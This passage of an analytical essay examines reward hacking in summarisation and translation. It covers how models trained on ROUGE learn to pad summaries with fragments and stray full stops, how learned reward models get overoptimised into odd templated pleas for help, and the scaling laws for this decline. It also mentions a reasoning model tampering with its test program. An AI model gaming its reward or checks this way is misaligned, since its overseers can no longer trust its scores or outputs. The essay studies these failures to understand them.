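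Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a closely related result for programs that label items. If a program's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by attaching a label whenever the probability that the item deserves it is at least half the F1 the program achieves. A program that can't tell which items deserve the label does best by attaching it to all of them, which Lipton and colleagues considered undesirable for rare labels. Similarly, if every word a summarisation model writes has the same chance $q$ of matching the reference, its F1 is $2qc/(c+r)$, where $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference. Half of that is always less than $q$, so the model raises its F1 by writing until it reaches the length limit.

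The threshold explains why summaries get longer, but the fragments also arise because some words are more likely than others to match the reference. Common words such as "the" and "in", and the names of the main people in the story, are likely to match until the summary has used them as often as the reference does. The words that complete a sentence are often unlikely to match because there are so many ways to complete it.

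Suppose the 53-word summary continues with "the minister said in", which adds 1.4 matches on average and raises F1 from 0.40 to 0.411. Finishing the sentence with "a brief written statement" adds four more words but perhaps only 0.4 of a match, which lowers F1 to 0.404. The summary therefore scores highest if the policy starts the sentence and leaves it unfinished.

A model ends its summary by choosing a special end marker from the same probability distribution as ordinary words. When samples that continue with a fragment score higher on average than the greedy summary, each training step shifts some probability from the end marker to the fragment.

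Rennie and colleagues ran into this problem with captions. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the early gains in CIDEr, although the version they used has safeguards against gaming by length and repetition. They solved it by counting the end marker as a word in the score. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains word sequences, ending in the marker, that no human caption has. CIDEr is not an F1 score, so the threshold of F1/2 doesn't apply to it exactly, but the fragments similarly added easy matches without requiring a complete sentence.

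A side experiment by Paulus and colleagues also fits the argument. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly. Their likelihood-trained model scored 14.81 on ROUGE-2 and 35.49 on ROUGE-L, which puts the thresholds for a new match at about 7% and 18% respectively. Many more continuations clear the lower threshold. A recall-only reward would also favour maximum length, because extra words would not lower the score. But it should then have done so for ROUGE-L too, and they mention the problem only for ROUGE-2.

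### Word order and full stops

The same argument applies to ROUGE-L, with the length of the longest common subsequence replacing $m$. An added word must extend that subsequence, so it has to occur in the reference and come in the right order. This should make fragments less rewarding, but the way ROUGE-L handles sentences makes it possible to get around the order requirement.

The earlier reference, "the minister resigned after the report was published", and the output "the report was published resigned" share the four-word subsequence "the report was published". The word "resigned" doesn't count because it comes before those words in the reference. If a full stop is added before "resigned" in the output, ROUGE-L compares it with the reference as a separate sentence and adds the match to the other four. This raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.77. Splitting text into very short sentences therefore removes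 most of the penalty for bad word order.

This argument holds only if the scoring program splits summaries at full stops and doesn't count the stops as words. If the program treats the whole summary as one sequence, chopping it into more sentences gives no advantage. If full stops count as words in ROUGE-1, the first three or four are near-certain matches, since a CNN/Daily Mail reference has about that many sentences, and any further ones match nothing. Paulus and colleagues reported F1 scores but did not state that the reward was F1 or how the scorer treated punctuation, so anyone applying the argument to their model has to assume that the reward was F1 and that the scorer handled full stops as described.

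Such details can easily distort a score. In one set of translation data, an early processing step had replaced each hyphen with a longer code. Standard software then split that code into 11 tokens, so a single hyphen counted as much in BLEU as a short sentence.

### Grammar without the likelihood loss

Likelihood training discourages fragments because reference sentences rarely break off in the middle. The self-critical loss has no term that discourages them. It uses the reference only to compute the score. Two summaries with the same matches get the same reward whether or not they are grammatical, so training can erode the model's initial fluency.

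Two things slow the loss of fluency. Early samples come from a fluent model, so most of what training reinforces is fluent too. Paulus and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0001 for reinforcement learning, a tenth of their rate for likelihood training, which keeps each update small. But neither returns the model to fluent writing once it has drifted away. After writing a first fragment, the model also has to continue from text unlike anything in its likelihood training, where its grammar is probably less reliable.

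The team warned that a model can game a metric like ROUGE without its summaries becoming more readable or relevant. They suggested that a language model, which likelihood training produces, is a better measure of readability. For this reason, they also trained a version that kept the likelihood loss.

### Learning or sharpening

All this assumes that the reward determines what the model learns, which Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. A likelihood-trained model puts most of its probability on a few words, so training rarely samples any others. If rewards are positive, these few words gain probability first, even when a less probable word would be better. The researchers call this the peakiness effect.

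One simulation of reinforcement learning used 30,715 possible tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started as most probable earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 updates, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, it hardly moved, even after a million updates. In the actual translation model, when the correct token wasn't ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

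In German-to-English translation, training with a reward based on BLEU raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When the team repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, however bad, BLEU rose to 30.72. They concluded that much of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning in translation might come from sharpening, in which the model becomes more confident in what it already preferred.

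Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran similar experiments under more varied conditions. When the model had already trained on the same data, they too found little to gain, about half a BLEU point at most. When it had trained on one kind of text and had to adapt to another, policy gradient training raised BLEU from 20.35 to as much as 24.86. Minimum risk training, a related method that compares several samples for each sentence, reached 27.08. (Choshen's team had proved that a common form of this method doesn't actually maximise the expected reward, but it worked best here.)

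A constant reward brought an average gain of only 0.09 points, even with a lower learning rate. Yet it sharpened the model's probabilities more than any of the informative rewards did, so sharpening alone cannot explain the gains from those rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling unlikely words more often moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found small gains on familiar data, and the second team thinks this may explain the success of the constant reward. Their results differ on baselines. Choshen and colleagues reported that subtracting a constant from the reward to make it average zero stopped their translation model from learning, while a running-average baseline added almost two BLEU points in the adaptation experiment. Neither result is much evidence of quality as people judge it. *Neural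 Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, cites one system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

The constant-reward result cannot carry over directly to self-critical training, because if every output gets a reward of 1, the greedy summary and the sample always score the same, the weight is zero and the model doesn't change. The captioning table is also hard to explain by sharpening alone, because the same starting model moved in different directions under different rewards.

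Sharpening does happen in self-critical training, though. For a photograph of a bird, the captioning models of Rennie and colleagues gave the same top caption before and after this training, "a white bird flying over a body of water", but the caption's average probability per word rose from about 0.63 to 0.98.

The same dispute has returned with large language models, mostly over rewards for correct answers instead of overlap. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes two camps. One finds that a model only becomes more consistent at problems it could already solve given enough attempts. The other finds that it reaches solutions the starting model practically never reaches. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first camp. Its experiments recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning by adjusting a few internal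 features, mostly related to formatting. *KARL* (2026), which studies agents on multi-step tasks, supports the second. Reinforcement learning raised the best score among $k$ attempts for every $k$, and some previously unsolved problems became solvable.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do. If the model already produces a full solution occasionally, reinforcement learning can make that solution common. If it has only the component skills, or lacks even those, the problem is different and harder.

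Reinforcement learning can easily teach a summariser to game an overlap score. The likelihood-trained summariser of Paulus and colleagues already produced "The Briton." as a complete sentence, so reinforcement learning only had to make such fragments more frequent. Common words and full stops will often be among a model's top few choices, and even in the sceptics' simulations, training can promote choices that already rank this high.

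## The 2017 experiment in which the best-scoring model was the least readable

Paulus and colleagues at the software company Salesforce wanted a summariser that could handle full news articles without repeating itself. They trained one model in three ways, measured each version's ROUGE scores and had people rate the summaries for readability and relevance. The version that scored highest on the metric used as its reward came last in both ratings.

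### The model and its three losses

The model uses recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running record of what came before. One part reads the article and another writes the summary. Before writing each word, the model gives every word of the article an attention score and draws mostly on the high-scoring words. Similar earlier models often returned to the same passage and repeated themselves. To prevent this, the team divided each article word's score by the total of its scores at earlier steps, so a passage counts for less once the model has used it. A second attention mechanism covers the summary written so far. The model can also copy words from the article, which helps with rare names.

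Another safeguard, applied only after training, stops the model from using the same three-word sequence twice in a summary. It sets the probability of any word that would complete a repeat to zero, because reference summaries almost never contain such repeats.

The team began with likelihood training. Starting from the resulting model, they trained one version on the self-critical loss alone, with ROUGE-L as the reward. (They also tried ROUGE-2, which led to the overlong summaries with abrupt endings mentioned earlier.) They trained another version on a mixed objective, a weighted sum of the self-critical loss $L_{rl}$ and the likelihood loss $L_{ml}$:

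$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016, but the two losses are on different scales. When the sampled and greedy summaries differ by 0.04 in ROUGE, each word of the sample has a weight of about 0.04, which is about 25 times the 0.0016 weight of each word in the reference.

The likelihood loss pushes the model less strongly than the reward does, but it probably matters because it is steady. The reward may raise the probability of a stray full stop after one sample and lower it after the next, while the likelihood loss favours the reference's wording every time. The likelihood loss also gets stronger as the model drifts, because it raises a word's score more when the word's probability is low. If the model has begun to break off its sentences, it gives low probabilities to the words that would complete them,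 so the likelihood loss raises those words most.

### Scores and ratings

For the human evaluation, the team picked 100 random test articles from CNN/Daily Mail. Raters hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each article with the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

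| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.59 points and lowered readability by 2.58. The most common fault the team saw in these summaries was a series of short, truncated sentences towards the end.

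The ROUGE scores offer slight evidence of this. Breaking a sentence destroys a word pair but no single words, so a model that gains matches through fragments should improve more on ROUGE-1 than on ROUGE-2. Compared with the likelihood-trained version, the version trained only on the reward scored 7.5% higher on ROUGE-1 and 6.3% higher on ROUGE-2, while the mixed version scored 4.1% and 6.8% higher.

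The fall in relevance is a bigger problem for ROUGE than the fall in readability, because the metric is supposed to measure relevance. Relevance fell by 0.82 points while the overlap rose, so one cannot say that training improved content and harmed only style. Part of the fall may be because raters gave no credit for content they had to piece together from fragments. That would still be a fair judgment, since readers would have the same trouble.

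### One article, three summaries

The team printed the summaries that all three versions produced for an article about the Formula One driver Jenson Button. A fault in his car kept him out of the Bahrain Grand Prix, which would have been his 100th race for McLaren. The reference summary covers this, Button's comments on Twitter during the race, how Lewis Hamilton was outperforming his team-mate Nico Rosberg, and the sport's coming debut in Azerbaijan.

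The summary from reinforcement learning alone starts with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. It then leaves out whom Button "has out-qualified" and becomes incoherent, ending with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained version's summary and 44.00 for the mixed version's.

Paulus and colleagues do not break this score down, but the matching words can be roughly counted by hand. If hyphenated words count as one and only identical forms match, the reference has 59 words and this summary has 51. The two good sentences contain 27 words, 12 of which match the reference. The fragments contain the other 24 words, 15 of which match. The good sentences alone would have an F1 of 0.28. Adding the fragments raises it to 0.49, close to the published score.

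Most of that gain comes from pieces of one reference sentence, about Hamilton finishing ahead of Rosberg. The fragments include both names and "finished ahead of", but they don't show who beat whom. Only three of the last eleven words match the reference ("in", "race" and "and"). That 27% is just above half the current F1, the threshold for raising the score, so the eleven words lift it from 0.485 to 0.491. The count only illustrates what kind of text scores well, because the reward in training was ROUGE-L and the model never trained on this test article.

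The rule against repeating three-word sequences may also have affected how the summaries ended. It applied only at test time, so a model that had learned in training to end with the same fragment several times would have had to use different fragments in its test summaries.

The other two summaries are easier to read, but both contain errors. In the likelihood-trained model's summary, Button has been in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013, although according to the reference summary, Formula 1 would only arrive there the following season. In the mixed model's summary, Button is someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the eleven races in the article were those since Hamilton and Rosberg collided in Belgium. The raters did not score faithfulness, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether either use of the reward made false statements more or less common.

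### How much the ratings support

The drop in readability is too large to be sampling error. Paulus and colleagues do not report how much the ratings varied, but if the difference between two versions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across articles, the standard error of the average difference over 100 articles would be 0.15. The readability drop of 2.58 would be 17 times that. The mixed version's leads over likelihood training, 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, would be only about twice the standard error. If the ratings were noisier, those leads could easily be chance.

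The side-by-side format may have exaggerated the gap, since broken text looks worse next to fluent text. The raters also scored the reference summaries without knowing which they were, but the published table omits those scores, so it is unclear how far 7.04 falls short of the score for a human-written summary. The evaluation compared only three versions of one model, with no summaries from other teams and no lead-3 baseline, which the mixed version beat by less than a point on ROUGE-1.

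The team repeated the training on New York Times articles but did not publish human ratings for them. The scores suggest that readability may have been affected differently there. Reinforcement learning alone beat the mixed objective by 2.18 points on ROUGE-L on CNN/Daily Mail, but by only 0.17 points on the New York Times articles (43.27 against 43.10). It also raised ROUGE-2 on those articles slightly more than ROUGE-1, by 3.08 points against 2.96, which would be unexpected if most of the extra matches came from fragments.

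One possible reason is the style of the references. The newspaper's abstracts are shorter, averaging 40 tokens, and contain almost no full stops, so the team split them into sentences at the semicolons. The models trained on this dataset also lacked attention over the summary's own words. Reinforcement learning alone may well have produced readable summaries here. Without ratings or printed examples for this dataset, the claim that it badly harms readability rests on the CNN/Daily Mail results.

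The mixed model is the main reason not to draw a general conclusion about overlap rewards from this experiment. It trained on the same reward, which accounted for most of the update at a typical step, and it got the best ratings of the three models. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the mixture solves the readability problem. They also conclude, with good support from their data, that a summariser should not be trained to optimise ROUGE alone.

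The first claim is harder to assess, because the mixed version also gained less on ROUGE-L. It scored 1.41 points above the likelihood-trained version, about 40% of the gain from reinforcement learning alone. Perhaps the likelihood loss preserved the grammar while the reward improved the content, as the team hoped. But it may only have slowed the training, in which case stopping the reinforcement-only version early, at the same ROUGE-L, would have given equally readable summaries. Testing this would have required human ratings of summaries from several points in training or several values of $\gamma$, but the team published results for only one value.

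### The same mixture in translation

Paulus and colleagues took the idea of mixing the losses partly from machine translation. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained their models on likelihood, then refined them on the reward plus 0.017 times the likelihood objective. The relative weight on likelihood was about ten times that in the Salesforce experiment, though the rewards differ too much for an exact comparison.

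Google's team used a reward they called GLEU, a relative of BLEU, because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall, calculated over all runs of one to four words pooled together. It rewards padding less than F1 does. Once an output is longer than the reference, precision is the smaller of the two, so an extra word raises the expected score only if its n-grams are more likely to match than the average n-gram so far. Under F1, when the output and reference are about the same length, the new n-grams need to be only about half as likely to match as the average.

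The refinement raised BLEU for English-to-French translation from 38.95 to 39.92. For English-to-German, the test score barely changed (24.67 before, 24.60 after), although BLEU had risen by about 0.4 on the team's tuning data. The team then combined eight English-to-French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate its translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

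| English-to-French system | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined with the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating did not rise. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that the gain may have been too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

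The table allows a rough check on the first two suggestions. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 and the rating by 0.59. At the same rate, another 0.81 of BLEU would raise the rating by about 0.14. An improvement that small could go undetected in a sample of 500 sentences if the ratings were noisy. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the refinement was useless, though it doesn't suggest any benefit either. Google's team was doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its tests on the company's production data.

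Later evidence for their third suggestion came from an experiment in which BLEU fell. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes translation models trained on BLEURT, a neural network that learned to predict human ratings. German-to-English BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94 and Japanese-to-English BLEU from 28.81 to 20.75, yet paid raters found that the new translations left out less of the original meaning. There were only 50 comparisons for each pair of models, with three raters each, and the raters found no significant improvement in fluency. Even so, a large fall in BLEU evidently need not mean a worse translation, so a rise of less than a point is weak evidence of a better one.

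The human ratings that Wu and colleagues collected at Google do not suggest the kind of collapse that Paulus and colleagues saw. The Google team kept the likelihood loss throughout and used a reward that discouraged padding. Translation also leaves less room for padding, since the source sentence largely determines the output's content and approximate length. The team did not have people rate a version trained on the reward alone, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

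### How AI safety writers retell the case

The summariser has since become a stock example of reward hacking. Weng (2024) gives it one sentence in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey on her blog, where she writes that a summarisation model exploits flaws in ROUGE to get a high score but produces "barely readable" summaries. *Reward hacking*, a set of slides for a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, presents the paper under the heading "Reward hacking ROUGE", in the same list as a reasoning model that tampered with the program testing it.

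Weng's sentence fairly describes the end of the Button summary, but it slightly overstates how unreadable the summaries were on average. Their mean readability was poor, at 4.18 out of 10, though even the Button summary opens with two clear sentences. More importantly, she doesn't mention the mixed version, which was trained on the same reward and got the best ratings of the team's models. Someone who knows the case only from her survey would think that training on ROUGE had simply failed. Weng also writes that research on practical ways to reduce reward hacking remains limited. She mainly means large language models trained on human feedback, but the paper behind her summarisation example proposed a remedy.

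Weng links to a Salesforce blog post in which Paulus and colleagues present the work as an advance in summarisation. The paper's abstract is misleading in the opposite direction to Weng's summary. It reports that "our model" scores 41.16 on ROUGE-1 and, in the next sentence, that people judged its summaries to be of higher quality. But the version that scored 41.16 was trained on the reward alone and was the one raters liked least, while the version they preferred scored 39.87.

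Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps the best-known list of such cases in an online spreadsheet. Neither *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post in which she announced it, nor the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues discusses the summariser. The 2018 post limits the list to behaviours that are clearly hacks and not just suboptimal solutions. The 2020 article adds that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

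A string of full stops and stray conjunctions at the end of a news summary seems to meet Krakovna's criterion, since it earns matches with the reference but gives the reader no information. Google's refined translations had a higher BLEU score but readers noticed no difference, which may be a failure of the metric but would not count as a hack by that criterion.

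## What happens to quality as optimisation gets stronger

The 2017 experiment compared finished models, so it could not show whether readability fell from the start of training or rose before falling. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries separately for ROUGE and for a reward that a neural network had learned from human judgments. They strengthened the optimisation in stages and had people judge the output at each stage. Quality rose and then fell under both rewards, but under ROUGE it peaked earlier and at a lower level.

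### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling optimises a score without any training. A model writes N summaries of the same text, a program scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N means stronger optimisation. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same way with ROUGE and a learned reward even though their scales differ. The result also doesn't depend on a learning rate or any other training setting.

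The drawback of best-of-N sampling is the compute it needs, since best-of-2048 generates 2,048 summaries for every one it keeps. It also doesn't train the model, so it can only select a summary that ends with stray full stops if the starting model happens to write one in its N attempts. A policy trained on ROUGE can learn to end every summary that way.

A simple formula gives the KL divergence between best-of-N output and the starting model's ordinary output. Rank all possible summaries by score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's output that scores below a given summary. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has the probability density $N u^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as N grows, so the divergence is

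$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 2048, $\log N$ is 7.62 and the fraction is almost 1, so the divergence is about 6.6 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). It is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Beyond the first few samples, each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats.

The calculation is exact if the scores vary continuously, so that no output occurs twice and no two outputs tie. But a language model has a finite set of possible outputs, and some may recur. Several research groups had quoted the formula as an equality before Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N picks the better one almost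 every time once N is large, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 6.6 at N = 2048 and keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound, along with bounds for other measures of divergence.

The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. If a model's most likely summary has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, the whole summary has a probability of about one in 750 million, and the error at N = 2048 is at most 0.011 nats. With a probability of 0.7 per token, the bound rises to 5.3 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. The true divergence is also smaller than the formula gives when different summaries have tied scores, which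 happens easily under ROUGE because it counts whole matches.

### A reward learned from human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues wanted a reward that reflected what readers value better than ROUGE does. They paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Before reading the post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

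The team then trained a reward model, a copy of a likelihood-trained summariser with an extra output layer that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. If labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer it 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer it and 1.31 if not. Unlike ROUGE, the finished reward model needs only the post and the summary, so it can score summaries of posts that have no reference.

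For reinforcement learning, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They started from a likelihood-trained model $\pi_0$ and rewarded the policy $\pi$ with

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. It holds the policy near familiar text and keeps the output varied. The main runs used $\beta = 0.05$, and the final policy with 1.3 billion parameters ended 18 nats from its starting model, so its average penalty was 0.9 points of reward. When two summaries differ by that much, the reward model predicts odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring one.

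Labellers preferred this policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times its size. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of its summaries and 20% of those from the likelihood-trained model of the same size.

Some of this improvement came from length, because the trained policies used more of the 48 tokens allowed and longer summaries can cover more of a post. When the team adjusted for length statistically, the larger policy's preference rate fell by about five points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over likelihood training.

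The comparison also doesn't show whether the labellers' time was well spent. They worked for thousands of hours on the training data. Having them spend as long writing good summaries for likelihood training might also have produced a strong model, but the team couldn't afford to try it.

### ROUGE under increasing pressure

On the Reddit posts, the human-feedback policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the likelihood-trained models, although readers preferred their summaries. This doesn't show what happens when ROUGE is the target, so Stiennon and colleagues tested that separately. They sampled summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter likelihood-trained model and used best-of-N, with N up to 2048, to select those that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Labellers compared the selected summaries with the posters' own.

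Optimising for ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries as N grew. Their quality peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower preference rate. The results suggest that quality then declined much faster. Even an earlier reward model, trained on about 75% as much data, did better than ROUGE.

The test gave ROUGE an advantage, because ROUGE compared each sample with the reference for the same post, which the reward models were not given. But the reference also limits ROUGE, because the highest possible score goes to a copy of it, and readers choosing between identical texts could only split evenly. A reward model can, in principle, identify summaries better than the poster's own.

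Broken sentences probably contributed less to the decline than in the 2017 experiment, since every sample came from a model that usually writes fluently. In one respect this makes the result more worrying, because a metric like ROUGE should be relatively hard to game when it is only used to choose among mostly readable summaries.

The team also measured how often each score agreed with labellers about which of two summaries was better, where guessing would give 50% agreement. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so high agreement could not come just from telling better models from worse ones.

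| Source of the summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B likelihood-trained, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B likelihood-trained, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B human feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B likelihood-trained, CNN/Daily Mail | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from likelihood-trained models, but no more often than chance on those from the human-feedback model. Part of the drop must come from these summaries being harder to tell apart, since labellers also agreed less with one another. But the 6.7B reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 20 points above chance to 12, while ROUGE's fell from seven or eight points above chance to none. On news articles, choosing the longer summary matched the labellers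 more often than ROUGE did.

The reward models also penalised errors that barely change an overlap score. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most n-grams intact, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

### Over-optimising the learned reward

The learned reward could also be gamed. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies on an earlier 1.3B reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. The policy moved 3.8 nats from its starting model at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

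One of these policies reached a divergence of 250 nats, and nearly all of its published summaries follow the same odd template. A Reddit user wrote that their fridge had been broken for a month, the landlord hadn't repaired it after numerous discussions, and they just wanted a cold beer. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest contains a claim of damage to the lease "both financially and relationally", an insult to the landlord and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent use similar phrases. The team notes that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

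These summaries look nothing like the fragments that ROUGE produced in 2017, but they may also have come from weaknesses in the reward. Most of the posts in the dataset ask for advice, so ending a summary with a request for it is usually appropriate. To test whether reward models would favour such a request where it didn't belong, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories. Their final 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the 6.7B model. If the earlier 1.3B model had the same bias, the pleas for help would have been an easy way to earn reward.

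Best-of-N could not have reached 250 nats in practice, because by the formula that would take about 10<sup>109</sup> samples. The fairest comparison between ROUGE and the learned reward is therefore the best-of-N test, which optimised both equally hard. The summaries from the 250-nat policy show how badly a learned reward can fail under much stronger optimisation, but there is no ROUGE result at that divergence to compare them with.

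At a given average reward, labellers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-N to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the starting model. A KL of 6.6 nats therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation for best-of-N as it does for reinforcement learning.

### The shape of the curve

Mapping such curves in detail with human judgments is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers to general written instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

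They found that the gold score depends on $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, it followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise.

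The peak follows by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Substituting this back gives the height of the peak:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(The maximum score occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself.) The same steps for reinforcement learning give the right-hand column of the table.

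| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Under best-of-N, the gain in quality disappears at twice the distance at which quality peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks with a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the gain has fallen by only 7%, and it doesn't disappear until 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples. In this example best-of-N can overshoot the peak but can hardly do serious damage, whereas a long reinforcement learning run can continue until the output is worse than at the start.

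Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small amounts of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same at every size, so the peak came later for larger proxies. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. ROUGE's early, low peak in the 2020 experiment fits this pattern if ROUGE counts as a particularly poor proxy, but this is only an analogy because Gao's team did not fit the curve to any overlap score.

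The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A 6B policy started with better answers than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one.

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty like the one Stiennon's team used did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If the result holds generally, a KL penalty can stop training near the peak gold score but can't increase that score.

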